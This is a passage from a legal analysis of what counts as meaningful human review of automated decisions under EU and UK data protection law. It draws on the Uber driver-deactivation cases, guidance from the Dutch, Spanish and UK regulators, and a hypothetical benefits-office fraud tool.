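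The regulator found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and to permanent deactivation if they persisted. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any account was permanently closed. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, so it is weak evidence of how many drivers lost income to temporary blocks. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

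The French regulator's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the Dutch regulator did not have to judge the quality of anybody's review. The size of the fine may persuade other companies to put a person into the process, but the case does not settle how long that person must spend on a review. If Uber produces evidence on appeal that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, the judges would have to decide whether that review was real.

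The four drivers in the Amsterdam case complained about the final closure of their accounts, which came after the risk team's work. The fine also covers the initial block on suspicion of fraud. If software blocks an account on Friday and an employee restores it on Monday, the driver has lost a weekend's income however carefully the employee worked. The same employee can therefore review the closure before it takes effect, but the block only afterwards. A company may have good reasons to stop a suspected fraud at once, but it then needs one of Article 22's exceptions.

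PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain data, is preparing a compensation claim. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a Dutch class action, a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. Both claims also concern decisions allegedly made with no human involvement.

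### What three regulators ask about a reviewer

Regulators' guidance covers the quality of review in more detail than the Uber cases do. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July. The draft covers people, technology, process and governance, and gives many examples. The final version has the same four parts, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) sets out its own criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. On 31 March 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) updated its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*

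None of these documents has the force of law. The Dutch regulator calls its questions a tool for organisations, not a checklist, and several consultation respondents asked what legal status the document would have.

All three regulators want the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole request when the file contains an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer's involvement does not count because he or she can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision. The Dutch and Spanish regulators also ask what happens to people who use their authority. An organisation that has bought an expensive system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many outputs they may dispute. In a Dutch example, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned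 how to change it in the system.

The ICO wants reviewers trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The AEPD expects a doctor who reviews an automated diagnosis to work in the relevant specialty. The Dutch regulator asks for knowledge of both the system and the subject. It asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm and whether they know how often the algorithm is wrong. If no one person has both kinds of knowledge, it suggests using a team.

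The regulators differ more about what information a reviewer should consider. In a Dutch example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker who clocked in late as an underperformer, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In a British example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although a manager who looked only at that data would not learn about a dentist's appointment.

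The ICO's general criterion similarly requires reviewers to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". The AEPD also wants them to have contextual data that the system ignored and anything else they think the case requires. The Dutch regulator warns that if reviewers have no room to judge which information matters, the decision could still be solely automated. The Dutch and Spanish approach is much closer to the own-judgment reading. It is better where the system's data are incomplete, because a reviewer who checks a wrong conclusion against the data that produced it will often find that the data support it.

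The AEPD illustrates time pressure with a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. The Dutch regulator does not specify an ideal review time but treats daily targets as a warning sign. The ICO's criteria do not include time, so a British worker would have to argue that a hurried reviewer had not really considered the data. Sufficient time falls under the interpretation that focuses on reviewers' authority, but reviewers also need it to form their own judgment.

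All three want the review to happen before the organisation applies the decision. The AEPD points out that this can be impossible when a system decides whether someone may board a flight or enter an event, since the person may have missed it before anyone can intervene. The ICO adds that the reviewer must be involved in every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a benefits supervisor only occasionally opened a file, the refusals in the unopened files would therefore not count as human decisions.

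The Dutch regulator also considers what the reviewer receives. A reviewer who gets a finished verdict, such as a label calling a pupil a "slacker", has less influence than one who gets several pieces of data and draws the conclusion. The regulator still accepts that a thorough analysis of a finished verdict can be meaningful.

The guidance comes closest to the reasons reading where it deals with records. The ICO tells organisations to document how a person was involved in the decision. The Dutch draft calls for reviewers who can justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it, which is more useful to a court. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents to the consultation suggested considering how far a reviewer must be able to give reasons. They also suggested letting reviewers record their disagreement with the algorithm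 so that outside supervisors could reconstruct the decision.

Monitoring supports the reading that judges human review by its results. The AEPD wants continuous review of the decision process, in some cases by more than one person. The Dutch draft proposes planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. It also proposes mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume every file contains a problem. It treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation, which is sensible because the rate reveals little on its own. None of the three regulators sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

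### Where the criteria pull against each other

These criteria can conflict. Records help a court check a review, but they can also discourage reviewers from overriding the system. Poland's employment advisors, who rarely overrode their algorithm, were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned them that the ministry would check corrected profiles and that they would have to explain their corrections. The Dutch regulator cites this example and acknowledges that monitoring can have a chilling effect. One remedy is to require the same explanation for confirming an output as for rejecting it, so that agreeing is no longer easier.

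The own-judgment and reasons readings also conflict. The Dutch regulator values human insight partly because people can consider things that are hard to put into a formula, and it admits that this insight is sometimes "nothing more than a feeling". In its example, a recruiter interviews an applicant and doubts their leadership qualities, then begins to doubt that judgment because an algorithm gave the cover letter a 9. Telling the recruiter to trust the feeling protects independent judgment, but the rejected applicant cannot contest a feeling. In a benefits case, a caseworker's unease could justify asking the claimant another question, but it would be a poor ground for stopping her income.

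The Dutch regulator notes that people may find a request for further documents unpleasant, and that a follow-up investigation can itself affect them significantly. Data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. These are reasons for a reviewer to ask only about the one discrepancy that matters, but they don't justify deciding without asking anything.

Responsibility for errors is hard to divide between reviewers and their organisations. The Dutch draft says that an organisation should not punish reviewers for a mistake, but also that they may face consequences for incorrect decisions. Respondents warned, as Elish had, that reviewers could take the blame for errors that began with wider choices. The regulator's position is workable if it means that organisations should correct careless work but not penalise a reasonable override that turns out to be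 wrong. Even then, a nervous caseworker may not trust the distinction.

### The UK puts "meaningful" into the statute

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of this UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The British legal test therefore includes the word "meaningful", which European regulators had to read into Article 22. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had long said that a rubber stamp does not count, so the change was smaller than it looks. The ICO also tells organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers often find a profile difficult to explain or challenge.

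The Act made a larger change to what happens when a review fails the test. In the EU, an organisation must qualify for one of three exceptions to make a solely automated decision with serious effects. In the UK, it may generally make such decisions if it provides safeguards, including human intervention on request, but it cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes approved in advance, as its legal basis. Tighter conditions apply when a decision uses special categories of data.

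A British employer can therefore choose between real review of every candidate and openly automated decisions with safeguards. It has less reason to pass off token review as real, because most decisions are no longer unlawful just for being automated. This openness may benefit affected people, who learn that they can ask for human review, although only after a refusal.

### Red candidates

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, describes tools that analyse written applications and skills tests and give each candidate a "fit" score. Most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions.

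In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. Although trained to review everyone, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though the manager had access to all the answers and clicked the button. Binns and Veale described this kind of uneven involvement in 2021.

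This finding is stronger than a general complaint about rushed managers because it shows which candidates get attention. A manager might spend ten minutes on each of 30 green candidates and five seconds on each of 120 red ones, for a total of 310 minutes, or about two minutes per candidate. An employer could report that average as evidence of review, although four-fifths of the candidates received almost none. An inspector would need to see the time spent on rejected candidates.

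The report does not give the number of employers that behaved this way, so it cannot show how common token review is. It cites a survey by Zinc, which runs background checks on job applicants, in which 37% of 1,000 British human resources and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

Managers and psychologists may help design an employer's scoring models and choose the weights, but the ICO does not accept this as meaningful involvement in a decision. Its reason is that design happens long before any decision about an actual candidate and so cannot directly alter a specific outcome. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, because doubling the weight given to "resourcefulness" will change many outcomes. But the designer has never seen the candidate's application and so cannot do a reviewer's job of responding to anything unusual in it. If design counted, every automated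 decision would have meaningful human involvement, and Article 22A would have nothing to regulate.

When a machine only applies a simple rule, the ICO regards whoever set the rule as having made the decision, as when a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others. A system makes its own decision when it evaluates or analyses personal information, as when a lettings platform combines someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive property. On this distinction, the benefits office's fixed income limit would be a simple rule, but the fraud tool would be making its own decisions. The manager did set a rule by choosing to flag every claim scoring 0.6 or more, but the score already contains the tool's evaluation of the claimant, so the rule should not turn the flags into human decisions.

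### What the benefits office would have to show

If a seasonal worker challenged the office's refusal, it would probably start by describing its procedure, as Uber did. Evidence on the criteria above could support or undermine that description.

| Item | Reading it mainly serves | Evidence of real review | Evidence of token review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority | Caseworkers clear flags themselves and suffer no penalty for it | Managers discourage clearances or limit their number |
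| Competence | Authority | Caseworkers know that the tool predicts corrections and that 72% of flags are wrong | They think that a flag means probable fraud |
| Information | Own-judgment | The file contains the claimant's payslips or her answer to a letter | Caseworkers see only the claim and the flag, and cannot ask for more |
| Time | Authority and own-judgment | Logs show enough time to read the documents in refused claims | One caseworker must finish all 500 flags in a week |
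| Timing | Authority | Payment continues until the caseworker decides | Payment stops as soon as the tool flags the claim |
| Records | Reasons | A note states the ground for refusal and the document that supports it | The file contains a tick beside "suspicion confirmed" |
| Monitoring | Results | Planted files show that caseworkers clear most honest claims and few fraudulent ones | The office counts only completed files |

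If the caseworker wrote to the seasonal worker, compared her payslips with the tax record and noted why the payslips did not explain the difference, all three regulators would very probably accept the review as meaningful. The exchange of letters would count in the office's favour, as the interview did for Uber.

Now suppose the caseworker studied the file for 20 minutes and refused the claim without contacting the claimant. Under the ICO's draft this could be enough, because the caseworker considered the data behind the flag. The Dutch and Spanish regulators would also want to know whether the caseworker was free to ask for payslips and had a reason not to. The Amsterdam court counted the lack of contact against Uber, so the office would need other evidence that the review could have changed the outcome. A note of the possible explanations the caseworker considered and rejected would help.

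Under the ICO's approach to red candidates, refusals are solely automated when an experienced caseworker confirms every flag at a glance. A log showing that the caseworker closed each file within seconds would be good evidence of this. An inspector who examined only the working conditions might still be satisfied.

The careful caseworker who believes that irregular earnings indicate fraud would meet nearly every criterion. Planted files would expose this mistake, but the mistake would not make the decision solely automated, so the seasonal worker would have to challenge the reasons for the refusal.

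She would also start with far less evidence than the office. She cannot see the logs, the training records or the results of planted files, but she knows whether anyone contacted her and whether the letter names a specific discrepancy or only reports "irregularities". Three of the Uber drivers had little more than that when they disputed the company's account of its risk team, and Uber then had to show what the team had done.
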